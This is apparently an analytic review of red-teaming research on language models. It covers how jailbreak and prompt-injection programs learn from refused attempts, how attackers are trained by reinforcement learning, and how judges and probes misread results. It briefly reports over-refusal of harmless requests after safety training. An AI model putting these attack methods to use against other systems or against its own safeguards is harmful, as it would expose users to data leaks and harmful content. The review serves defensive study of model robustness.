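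Sorting the results by topic shows weak points that sorting by attack does not. With tree search and persuasion combined, Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware (26.7%), Fable 5 on misinformation (21.7%) and Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation (45.6%). These are the extremes of 165 results, and the smallest topic has only 28 requests, so chance has probably inflated some of these rates. But some differences between models are too large to be due to chance. On exploit development, Opus 4.8 failed 21.9% of the time and neither Fable model failed.

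### What a zero can mean

So far I have treated every failed attempt as a refusal, which is how most such tables treat them.

 

Many of the failed attacks in Franco's study drew empty replies. Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty answer to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. Among answered attempts, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5, so most of Fable 5's apparent advantage disappears. Persuasion still succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 (3.1%) than against Fable 5 (0.7%). These comparisons are imperfect because each model answered a different set of prompts, and Fable 5 may have returned nothing to the prompts that would otherwise have worked. The owner of a chatbot can count a blank reply as a successful defence, but an attack designer can't tell whether it came from the model, a filter or a technical fault. Other studies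 don't separate these cases. The main judge in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), which covers about 215,000 responses, counts provider blocks and connection errors as refusals.

Some attacks succeed even though the reply looks like a refusal. In a small sample of confirmed successes against Fable 5.1, Franco found that about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied what the attacker wanted. A tester who reads only the first line would count these as refusals. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) has the same problem. Its method looks for internal changes that make a jailbroken model refuse again, but it measures refusal by the first token of the reply, so it fails when a reply opens like a refusal and then complies.

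Other attempts fail even though the model never refuses. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts failed attacks by cause. The common cause was an unhelpful answer, in which the model replied only briefly or vaguely to the harmful part of the request because the attack had surrounded it with so much irrelevant material. Models more often rejected PAIR, the iterative refinement attack in Franco's study, outright, which suggests that they recognized the harmful request despite its disguise. Both kinds of failure score zero, but they call for opposite changes. Heavier disguise might help an attack that models reject outright, but it would make things worse for one that already hides its request under too much other text. Maple and colleagues add that the judge, too, may fail to decode a disguised answer.

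A 0% success rate may also hold only for the requests used in the test. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models, and on one set of requests, LLM-Adaptive and ReNeLLM never succeeded against Qwen2.5-Max. On a second set, chosen to overlap as little as possible with the first, they succeeded 74% and 66% of the time, respectively. The team does not explain the increase. Some figures for the same model and attack differ between their tables, so an error is possible. A red team should repeat the test before relying on the result.

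The first set came from HarmBench, a public benchmark, so the newer models might have refused its requests because they had seen them in training. To find out how much this could matter, Xu and colleagues trained two older models on HarmBench. The average success rate against them fell by 27.9 points to 32.1%. The two most robust newer models were still lower, at 19.8%, so exposure could explain part of their resistance but probably not all of it. (The team reports a similar fall on the new requests. That figure is doubtful, because all 13 results for one model there are identical to the other model's results on HarmBench.)

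Testers usually attack a model in its default state. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) describes tests that used system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model, to induce different personalities. Robustness changed with the personality, so a model that refused every attack when tested without such a prompt may not do so in a product that uses one.

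### Comparing hidden states

Researchers can't tell all these cases apart from replies alone, so some look inside the model. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. These lists are called hidden states, and anyone with the model's weights can record them.

Xu and colleagues compared the hidden states of successful and failed prompts from the same attack. At each layer they averaged the states of the successes, averaged those of the failures, and measured how far the two averages differ in direction. With cosine distance, the measure is

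μ = 1 − cos(average of successes, average of failures)

It is 0 if the two averages point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. For most attacks the similarity fluctuated in the early layers and dropped sharply at the last one.

The drop at the last layer explains less than it seems to, because that layer determines the next word. Prompts that the model is about to answer should differ there from prompts it is about to refuse, whatever the reason. It is more interesting that for two of the attacks, Multijail and GPTFuzzer, the states began to diverge in the middle layers. Even this could reflect the topic of the requests. If requests about fraud succeed more often than requests about weapons, the averages for successful and failed prompts will also differ in subject matter. Comparing successful and failed versions of the same request would control for topic.

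The measure also works only when an attack sometimes succeeds, so it fails where a model is most robust. On GPT-OSS-120B, 15 of the 30 attacks had no successes.

*HARC* (2026) gives a more direct reason to distinguish refusing a request from detecting its harm. The researchers found one direction in the hidden states that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model will refuse. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions diverge most in the late layers. Where they are nearly at right angles, a prompt can activate one without the other. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply, which the researchers suspect happens in some jailbreaks. It could also refuse a harmful request without representing it as harmful, perhaps because the format looks suspicious.

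Researchers can test whether an internal difference between jailbreak prompts and harmless ones matters by interfering with it. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) bypassed selected layers in which the two differed. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact, so those layers contribute to the success of many jailbreaks. But the paper counted garbled output as a stopped jailbreak, so the result doesn't show that the model recognised the harm in those 78 cases.

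### Can a probe predict which attacks will fail?

If researchers understand why a model refuses some attacks, they should be able to predict the outcome of an attack they have not studied. Kirch, Field and Casper (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, ran such a test. They made 10,800 attempts to jailbreak Gemma-7B-IT, a small model from Google, using 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to predict from the prompt alone whether an attempt would succeed. Half the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

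On attack methods that also appeared in the training data, a linear probe predicted success or failure correctly 93% of the time and a small neural network 87%. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a probe can do well just by recognising the method. Most of the 35 methods rarely worked, while the best succeeded 83% of the time. By the paper's figures, the nine strongest methods produced about 76% of all successes but only 19% of all failures. A rule that predicts success for those nine and failure for the rest would be right about (76% + 81%) / 2 ≈ 78% of the time, without using the hidden states.

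The probes generalized poorly in a harder test, where they had to predict the results of one of the nine methods after training only on the other eight. Average accuracy fell to 64% for the linear probe and 59% for the neural network, and for some methods the probes did worse than guessing.

Even so, using the neural network probe to push the model's hidden states towards "success" raised its compliance with harmful requests from 17% to 74%. The linear probe raised compliance only to 26%, although it predicted success more accurately. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found the cause of a refusal.

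Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) repeated the work on five models in an expanded version of the paper. On familiar attacks, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. On methods left out of training, their average accuracy was typically below 70%, and they often did worse than guessing. The probes transferred better only on a Mistral model without specific safety training, which is discouraging for the study of robust models. All five models are also small, and outsiders can't inspect the hidden states of models such as Fable 5.

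The probes may transfer poorly partly because they pick up wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that simple counts of short word sequences flagged malicious requests about as well as probes did. The probes had learned trigger words and typical phrasings of instructions rather than harmful meaning. Kirch's probes had a different task, predicting success, but could have taken similar shortcuts.

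Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of probe might still find a mechanism common to all jailbreaks. For now, a red team that thinks it knows why a model refused an attack should treat that explanation as a guess and test it by predicting the result of an attack it has not yet run.

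## How does an attack program learn from attempts that were refused?

A red team can test a guess about why a model refused by running another attack, and a program can repeat that test thousands of times. Usually, one language model writes the attacks, the target model answers, and a judge scores the answers. Some programs train the attacking model, but those in this section leave its weights unchanged. They store what they learn as text or scores and use it to guide the next attempt. They differ mainly in how long they keep this information.

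### Starting again with every request

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, the iterative refinement attack mentioned above. After each failure, the attacking model receives its earlier prompts, the target's replies and the judge's verdicts. It writes a short note on how to improve, then a new prompt, which is all the target receives.

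For each request, the team ran 30 of these conversations side by side, with at most three attempts in each. They preferred many short conversations because most successes came on the first or second attempt. Longer conversations helped less and less, and very long ones did worse because the attacking model got stuck in a loop. Much of PAIR's success therefore comes from starting new conversations. Without the written notes, success against Vicuna, a weakly protected open model, fell from 93% to 87%. PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests against GPT-4, but on only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2.

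*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) describes TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), an extension of PAIR. The attacking model writes several variants of each prompt, and a second model discards those that no longer ask for the original information. The program sends the rest to the target, scores the replies from 1 to 10, and develops only the best prompts further. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests and PAIR on 44%. With only one variant per step, TAP's success rate fell to 48%, so most of its advantage came from branching, while pruning mainly reduced the number of queries.

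TAP also needs a good judge. Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge reduced TAP's success rate from 84% to 4%. The weaker judge marked failed attempts as successes, so the program stopped too early.

Both programs discard everything they have learned when they move on to the next request, so if 40 requests about fraud fail for the same reason, each program has to find that reason 40 times.

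### Keeping what raised the score

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that builds a lasting library of strategies. The program searches its log for pairs of attempts where one scored higher. A language model compares the two prompts and describes what may have made the difference, and the program stores this description as a strategy. It can add a strategy even if neither attempt fully succeeded, as long as the score rose.

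The program stores each strategy with an embedding of the target's reply to the weaker attempt. An embedding is a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. When the target later gives a similar reply, the program looks up the strategies that raised the score last time. If they raised it only slightly, the program prompts the attacking model to avoid them.

AutoDAN-Turbo averaged a 57.7% success rate against eight models, compared with 26.0% for TAP. It could make up to 150 attempts per request in each of several rounds, and it built part of its library on the same requests used in the final test. A version with a smaller attacking model reached 83.8% against GPT-4 Turbo but only 1.6% against Claude 2.1.

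*JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran the programs against eight mostly newer models, with at most ten attempts per request, and the ranking reversed. On requests from HarmBench, TAP averaged 54.6%, PAIR 39.7% and AutoDAN-Turbo 29.6%. Ten attempts give AutoDAN-Turbo little chance to use its library, and it can't use it at all on the first attempt because it has no reply to look up.

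### How ASTRA files an attempt

In November 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented *ASTRA*, a program that writes a note on every attempt, including outright failures. It repeats five steps:

1. The program embeds the harmful request and looks for notes on similar requests.
2. The attacking model reads these notes and writes a prompt. If there are no relevant notes, it invents its own approach.
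3. A judge scores the target's reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as success.
4. A language model writes a diagnosis of why the attempt earned that score.
5. The program stores the diagnosis under the original request, in one of three stores.

| Store | Score | What the note records | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 10 | Why the attempt worked and how to use the strategy again | Reuse |
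| Promising | Above 5 and below 10 | What helped, what held it back and what to change | Repair |
| Ineffective | 5 or less | Why it failed and what to avoid | Avoidance |

ASTRA files its notes by request, so unlike AutoDAN-Turbo, it can use them on its first attempt. But two requests on the same topic may fail for different reasons, and the request alone doesn't show which defence stopped the earlier attempt.

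The avoidance notes can be misleading, because one failure is weak evidence against a strategy. A strategy that works one time in five will fail on its first try 80% of the time. If that failed attempt scores 5 or less, ASTRA records the strategy as one to avoid.

JailbreakSkill handles this problem with a running tally. It starts with 16 ways of rewriting a request, called skills, and chooses among them with a standard formula:

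priority = average score + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

*n* is the number of times the program has tried this skill on requests of the same kind, *N* is the total for all skills, and *c* is a fixed weight. The second term is large for a skill with few tries. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and *c* is 0.5. One skill has averaged 0.3 over 20 tries, and another has averaged 0.2 over two. Their priorities are about 0.50 and 0.82, so the program tries the second skill again despite its lower average.

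The tally raised average success on HarmBench to 68.1%, from the 60.7% expected when the skills are tried in random order. Wen and colleagues got this gain without any written diagnosis, so a program can learn something useful from scores alone.

### Why give a failure a score?

Suppose three strategies score 1, 4 and 8 on the same request, and each revision would add two points. Success requires a 10.

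| Strategy | Score | Pass or fail | Revisions still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Fail | 5 |
| B | 4 | Fail | 3 |
| C | 8 | Fail | 1 |

With only the information that all three attempts failed, a program has no basis for choosing C. Picking an attempt at random and revising it until it succeeds takes three revisions on average, while using the scores to pick C takes one. Real scores don't rise this steadily, and a judge may give 8 to a friendly but useless answer that no revision will improve.

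Experiments give mixed results on whether scores help an attack program more than a simple pass or fail. When Liu, Chen and colleagues replaced ASTRA's scores with pass or fail, its average success rate against five models fell from 71.9% to 62.1%. When Mehrotra and colleagues did the same with TAP, its success rate rose from 84% to 86%, a difference of one request in 50. TAP uses scores only within a single request, to choose which prompts to develop and to guide the attacking model's next revision. ASTRA also uses them to sort the notes it keeps for later requests, and pass or fail doesn't distinguish a near miss from any other failure. This may explain the different results, though neither team tested it.

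### How well ASTRA worked

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested ASTRA on 400 HarmBench requests against eight models, with up to ten queries per request and GPT-4o as the judge. ASTRA succeeded on 80.6% of requests on average, compared with 60.0% for CodeAttack, the best of six rival methods. Its successful attacks took 2.4 queries on average.

ASTRA's results varied widely by model. It reached 98.5% against Gemini 2.0 Flash but only 36.0% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most resistant target, where CodeAttack reached 26.3%. Against Llama 3 8B, ASTRA did worse than ReNeLLM, with 54.5% compared to 68.0%. All eight targets date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so these figures don't show how ASTRA would do against current models.

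ASTRA's lead over the older programs may also depend on how its team ran them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (ASTRA) and Wen and colleagues (JailbreakSkill) both tested TAP against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench, with ten queries per request and GPT-4o as judge. The ASTRA team measured a success rate of 36.0%, and the JailbreakSkill team measured 64.3%. Differences in the attacking model or the judge's instructions could explain the gap. The two teams' figures for ReNeLLM were much closer, at 70.1% and 72.5%, so ASTRA's lead over ReNeLLM on this model is more believable.

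Another problem is that GPT-4o both guided ASTRA and judged the final results. When it mistakes a failed attempt for a success, the error inflates the results and also leads ASTRA to store the failed strategy for reuse. Using a separate model to judge the final results would show how much this matters. AutoDAN-Turbo used different models for these two jobs.

### Do failures or successes bring the gain?

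Liu, Chen and colleagues ran ASTRA against five of the models with one store removed at a time, and once without retrieving any past notes. The table includes the two models that resisted ASTRA most.

| Version | Average of five models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ASTRA | 71.9% | 36.0% | 54.5% |
| Without effective store | 58.6% | 23.0% | 41.0% |
| Without promising store | 65.3% | 35.0% | 44.0% |
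| Without ineffective store | 65.4% | 33.0% | 46.8% |
| Without retrieval | 48.5% | 17.5% | 38.5% |

The store of successes is the most valuable of the three. Removing it lowered performance by 13.3 points on average, compared with 6.6 for the promising store and 6.5 for the ineffective store. The latter two both hold attempts that did not fully succeed. If the losses from removing each of them add up, failures and near misses together contribute about as much as successes.

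The evidence for robust models is mixed. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the attack lost 13.0 points without its store of successes, but only 3.0 points or less when either of the other stores was removed, which could be chance. On Llama 3 8B, it lost 10.5 points without the promising store and 7.7 points without the ineffective store, which together exceed the 13.5 points it lost without the successes.

ASTRA normally retrieves three notes from each store, so removing a store also cuts the attacking model's notes from nine to six. Success generally rises with the number of notes, up to a point, so some of each loss may come from having fewer notes, whatever they contain. A fairer test would keep the number at nine and change only the mix.

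A program can improve by learning only from its failures. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, built one for prompt injection against computer-use agents, which are models that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It starts with 11 general principles written by people. After each failed attempt, a language model reads a log of what the agent did and proposes new principles for later attempts. The team compared this program with a version that had only the original 11 principles, allowing each up to ten attempts on each of 50 cases.

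| Target | Original principles only | With principles from failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% | 28% |

Xiong and colleagues then froze the library and allowed one attempt on each of 50 new cases. Success rose from 12% to 20% against Opus 4.8 and from 6% to 26% against Gemini. The gain against Opus 4.8 is only four cases, but extra attempts can't explain the improvement. The team checked the computer's files, services and permissions to see whether each attack had worked, so these figures don't depend on a language model's judgement.

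SIR shows that a library built from failures is better than no additions. It doesn't compare failures with successes as a source of new principles, or test whether the failures were necessary. The language model might have generated equally good principles without the logs. A team could test this by prompting it for the same number of principles with and without access to the failures.

Another prompt-injection program, PIMiner, turns successful attacks into a library of strategies, then uses repeated failures to narrow the cases for which it recommends them (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Agent Against Agent*). The team compared it with a PAIR-style attacker that remembers only the current case. Adding the library and a memory of other recent cases raised average success by about 20 points with one attacking model and 18 with another. The team left Claude Opus 4.5 out of this comparison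 because attacks on it rarely worked, so the result doesn't show whether memory helps against the most robust of their nine targets.

### Learning or persistence?

JailbreakSkill also learns from failures in a second stage. The program takes the requests that its original skills failed on and groups them by type of harm. A language model looks for common causes of failure within each group and writes new skills, and the program then tries each request up to 20 more times. Average success against five models rose from 56.7% to 74.2% on AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, and from 54.5% to 67.9% on HarmBench.

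These gains combine the effects of new skills and more attempts. ReNeLLM, which keeps no library, also gained when Wen and colleagues raised its limit from ten attempts to 30. Its average rose by 16.4 points on AdvBench and 17.8 on HarmBench, compared with 17.5 and 13.4 for JailbreakSkill. JailbreakSkill started from a higher rate and so had less room to improve, but most of its improvement is hard to distinguish from the effect of more attempts.

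GPT-5.4 is an exception. On AdvBench, JailbreakSkill's success rate against it rose from 13.9% to 62.5% with more attempts, while the four rival methods gained 9 to 16 points from the same increase. The new skills evidently worked where the original ones had failed. On HarmBench, however, JailbreakSkill gained only 14.2 points against the same model, about as much as ReNeLLM.

The rule for accepting new skills is also lenient. JailbreakSkill keeps a skill if it succeeds on at least one request on which all earlier attempts had failed. Suppose a useless skill has a 1% chance of success on each of 100 such requests. If the attempts are independent, it would pass this test about 63% of the time. Testing each new skill again on other requests would remove many of the skills that passed by luck.

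### Can a program trust its own diagnosis?

A language model's explanation of a refusal is a guess, because the model has no access to how the target reached its decision. The target's stated reason may not help much, since it can be plausible but have little to do with the actual cause. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that not every failure reflects a refusal or a defence. They treat each new principle as a candidate and judge it by how later attacks perform.

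The diagnoses seem to be useful. When Liu, Chen and colleagues gave ASTRA's attacking model raw logs instead of written notes, average success fell by 10.2 points. But the notes may help even when their diagnoses are wrong, either because they are easier to use than a long log or because they prompt the attacking model to try something different. Swapping notes between failed attempts, so that each describes the wrong refusal, could test whether the diagnoses matter. If success stayed the same, the explanations would not be what helps.

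Some programs look for patterns across many failures instead of relying on a single diagnosis. *TreeTeaming* (2026), which attacks models that can read images, diagnoses each failed attempt and then looks for each strategy's most common cause of failure. This reduces the effect of occasional mistakes, but it doesn't help if the diagnosing model makes the same mistake every time, such as attributing failures to the wording when a filter is responsible.

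A program can learn even less from short refusals. If a target answers every attempt with the same sentence, every attempt is likely to get the lowest score, so a scale from 1 to 10 is no more informative than pass or fail. AutoDAN-Turbo would also look up the same strategies each time, because it searches by the target's reply. This may be one reason feedback helps against some models and not others, as the comparison of refused attacks suggested. A program can still learn which strategies worked on other requests, which would make successes more valuable than failures against such a target. ASTRA's results on Claude 3.7 Sonnet fit this explanation, but one model isn't enough to establish it.

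SIR's logs gave it much more information than a short refusal would. They included the agent's actions, its comments on what it was doing and, where the service provided one, a summary of its reasoning. The clearest evidence that attack programs can learn from failures therefore comes from a setting where failures are unusually informative. A developer's own red team can get similar detail by recording whether the model or a filter stopped each attempt.

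## Can a model be trained to find new attacks when almost every attempt fails?

The programs in the previous section store what they learn in notes and tallies, without changing the model that writes their attacks. A red team can instead train that model, adjusting its weights until it tends to write the kinds of prompt that have worked, so it no longer has to look anything up. But this training depends on successful attacks, which are rare against a robust model.

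### How an attacker learns from rewards

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores what a model does and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For an attacker, one round of training goes like this:

1. The attacking model writes several prompts for the same harmful request.
2. The target model answers each one.
3. A judge gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
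4. The training program converts each reward into an advantage, which shows how much better or worse the attempt did than expected.
5. The program adjusts the attacking model's weights. Prompts with a positive advantage become more likely and prompts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

Methods differ in what they use as the expected reward in step 4. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train models to reason, uses the average of all the attempts on the same request:

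A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

An attempt's advantage A is its reward r minus the mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose the attacker makes eight attempts and one succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.3307. The success gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.3307 ≈ +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125 / 0.3307 ≈ −0.38. The success therefore counts seven times as much as each failure.

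If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from them. The same happens if all eight succeed. (The standard deviation is also zero in both cases, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

### Why a robust target teaches so little

GRPO can learn only from a group of attempts that contains both a success and a failure, and the table shows how often this happens in a group of eight independent attempts.

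| Success rate per attempt | Useful groups | Attempts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 1% | 8% | 104 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |

Larger groups don't solve the problem. At a success rate of 1%, 800 attempts contain about eight successes however the program divides them.

Judge errors do more damage here than in ordinary testing. If a target never complies but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its answers, about 15% of the groups will contain a false success. That is nearly twice the share of groups that would contain a real success if 1% of attempts worked. Each false success usually gets the full +2.65, so training teaches the attacker to fool the judge.

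### Getting more out of failed attempts

Like ASTRA's scores, a graded reward can separate near misses from other failures. OpenAI used one to train GPT-Red, an attacking model announced in July 2026. In jailbreak training, the reward measured how close the target's answer came to a maximally harmful one (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). An attempt that drew out a slightly more harmful answer than the others could then receive a positive advantage even though it failed.

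A drawback of graded rewards under GRPO is that when nearly all attempts fail, small random differences in the judge's scores can steer training as strongly as real progress. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the differences. If seven attempts score 1 out of 10 and the eighth scores 3, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been the only success. It would also get +2.65 if it had scored 1.1.

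The red team can also let the attacker practise before an attempt counts. CyberScoop reported that an earlier OpenAI attacker, trained against the company's Atlas browser agent, could send an injection to a simulator and see how the agent would react. GPT-Red has a similar tool, which it uses to send draft attacks to the target, read the results and revise. Only its final attack earns a reward, and testing many drafts first gives it a much better chance of finding one that works. The training program runs the final attack afresh, which favours reliable attacks because a draft that worked once by luck will probably fail when rerun.

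Wallace and colleagues used this tool to compare the same attacker with and without feedback, a comparison the tables of refused attacks couldn't provide. One version made independent attempts, and the other saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. With the same number of queries, the version with feedback succeeded more often, and its lead grew as both were given more queries. The attacker's weights stayed fixed, so this gain came from feedback alone.

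A third remedy is to start with weaker target models and bring in the strong one once the attacker has improved. If an attacker succeeds 20% of the time against a weak model and 1% against a strong one, 83% of its groups of attempts are useful against the weak model and 8% against the strong one. This helps only if the tricks that beat the weak model lead towards those that beat the strong one, but half of the 30 attacks that had worked on other models failed completely against GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI took a related approach with GPT-Red, training it against older and newer models, though Wallace and colleagues do not describe moving from easy to hard in stages.

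### Self-play as a game

Self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically. The attacker and defender train at the same time, starting with a defender the attacker can beat. Each successful attack becomes a training example for the defender, so the defender improves as the attacker does. Ideally, neither side wins every time.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, built a system of this kind called Self-RedTeam. They describe it as a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. A single model plays both sides, first rewriting a plain request as the attacker and then answering the rewritten version as the defender. Each side reasons before it acts, but the other side sees only the result.

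Half the original requests are harmless. The attacker rewrites these to look suspicious, and it wins points if the defender refuses. A judge model called WildGuard decides whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender's reward has one part for harm and another for refusing at the right time:

| Request | Defender's answer | Harm part | Refusal part |
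|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | + | + |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | − | − |
| Harmless | Safe, helpful answer | + | + |
| Harmless | Refusal | + | − |

The attacker gets the same amounts with the signs reversed.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of the game, no prompt draws an unsafe answer at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose a refusal scores zero for the defender and an unsafe answer scores less than zero. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender's average score would fall below zero. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the two players would not be at equilibrium.

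The proof doesn't show that training will ever reach this state. It also counts an answer as unsafe only if the judge scores it below zero, so its guarantee doesn't cover harmful answers that the judge wrongly scores as safe. The game Liu, Jiang and colleagues actually ran is no longer strictly zero-sum, because they added rewards for keeping to the required format and, for the attacker, for preserving the original intent of each request.

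Their training method also differs from GRPO in that it compares each attempt with the whole batch, separately for attackers and defenders, instead of with other attempts on the same request. If one attempt in a batch of 100 succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +9.95 and each failure gets about −0.10, before a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A request on which every attempt fails then still has some effect on training. The drawback is that an attack on an easy request gets credit partly because the request was easy.

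### What Self-RedTeam achieved

Liu, Jiang and colleagues started from a Llama 3.1 8B model whose safety training had been removed. They compared self-play with training the defender on a fixed collection of attacks, and ran both with and without extra examples of ordinary conversation. These are the results on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful:

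| Model | ASR on harmful requests | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Official Llama 3.1 8B, with safety training | 67.5% | 98.4% |
| Fixed attacks | 69.5% | 94.4% |
| Self-play | 53.6% | 91.8% |
| Fixed attacks and conversation examples | 43.2% | 89.4% |
| Self-play and conversation examples | 24.0% | 80.6% |

The paper's headline improvement of 65.5% matches the fall in ASR from 69.5% to 24.0%, which combines the effects of self-play and the conversation examples. With the examples on both sides, self-play reduced the ASR from 43.2% to 24.0%, a fall of 44%. Without them, the fall was 23%.

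Some of this gain came from refusing more often. With the conversation examples, the self-play model refused 19.4% of the harmless requests, while the model trained on fixed attacks refused 10.6%. A version of self-play without private reasoning had an ASR of 6.2%, but it answered fewer than half of the harmless requests. Training also made the model worse at following precise instructions. The best self-play model scored 59.2% on a test of this skill, down from 73.8% for the starting model, though its scores on knowledge tests hardly changed.

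Because the attacker and defender shared one set of weights, the model sometimes refused to write attacks as it became a safer defender.

### What GPT-Red is allowed to attack

OpenAI trained GPT-Red as a separate attacker, mostly on prompt injection. The training covered both what Wallace and colleagues call indirect injections, which are hidden in material that the target model reads, and direct injections, in which the user tries to override the product developer's instructions.

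For indirect injections, GPT-Red can change either one tool response, such as a search result or the body of an email, or a small set of unprotected files. It can't change files that the agent treats as authoritative. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will replace. It can query the target a limited number of times. After a query, it sometimes sees everything the target did, and often the probabilities the target assigned to its words. It therefore learns more from a failure than an outsider who sees only the reply.

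These limits also determine what counts as a success. An attacker that could rewrite the whole conversation would succeed easily and learn nothing useful, so ordinary code and AI judges reject attacks that break the rules. Rejected attacks score zero.

OpenAI built the training tasks by converting tasks it already used to teach its models useful skills, including web research, email, programming and operating a computer through screenshots. In some, GPT-Red has to deliver its attack as an image. One round of self-play then runs as follows:

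1. The program picks a task, a defender model, a goal for the attacker and the place where the attack will go. The goal might be to leak simulated private data or delete a folder.
2. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack.
3. The program checks that the attack is valid, inserts it and lets the defender continue from there.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
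5. The program updates both models.

The two rewards in step 4 are usually not exact opposites, because the defender is also rewarded for completing the user's task. A defender that stopped working whenever it saw anything odd would resist every attack but lose that part of its reward.

Jailbreak tasks need two further filters. One rejects attacks in which the attacker supplies the forbidden content and asks only for a translation or similar change, because the attacker would learn nothing new from the answer. The other rejects prompts that do not look like a plausible conversation.

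GPT-Red started with the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained against models up to and including GPT-5.5. Its training run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published safety run of its kind.

### When an attacker finds only one trick

Reinforcement learning rewards an attacker for succeeding but not for trying a variety of attacks. Suppose an attacker uses two tricks equally often, and one works 30% of the time and the other 20%. Measured against the overall average of 25%, the first trick has an average advantage of about +0.12 standard deviations and the second −0.12. Each update makes the first trick more common, so the second is tried less often and may eventually disappear, even though it would have exposed a separate weakness.

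In the Self-RedTeam experiments, an attacker trained against a fixed defender kept returning to a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when the original request was about something else. By the end of training, only about half of its rewritten requests kept the original intent. With self-play, where the defender also trains, the attacks were 21.8% more varied by a measure that compares the meanings of sentences. A trick stops working once the defender has learned to resist it, so the attacker has to look for another.

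Self-play against one defender may not be enough. In OpenAI's early experiments, attackers trained this way often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. This is compatible with the finding of Liu, Jiang and colleagues, who showed only that self-play produced more varied attacks than training against a fixed defender. OpenAI addressed the problem by using many defenders, each robust to different attacks, so that no single trick worked on all of them. To check the result, the team trained an attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks found for each model on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

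A red team can also reward variety directly. In 2024, OpenAI described two ways in which automated red teams went wrong: they repeated known attacks, or they produced new ones that didn't work. A reward for novelty alone would encourage the second fault. One simple alternative multiplies success by novelty:

reward = success × (1 − similarity to earlier attacks)

Similarity to earlier attacks is measured from 0 to 1. A successful attack with a similarity of 0.9 earns a reward of 0.1, and one with a similarity of 0.3 earns 0.7. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is. The choice of similarity measure matters because the attacker could learn to reword one trick until it scores as new.

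### How GPT-Red compares with human attackers

According to *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the system, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios in one test, while human red teamers succeeded in 13%. The test used OpenAI's own copy of a public competition in indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

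Part of the gap comes from practice on the target. In the same setting, an ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote a single attack without querying the target did about as well as the humans. It did much better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. The target was also an older model that OpenAI had not trained on attacks from a strong automated red team. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may still find scenarios and kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

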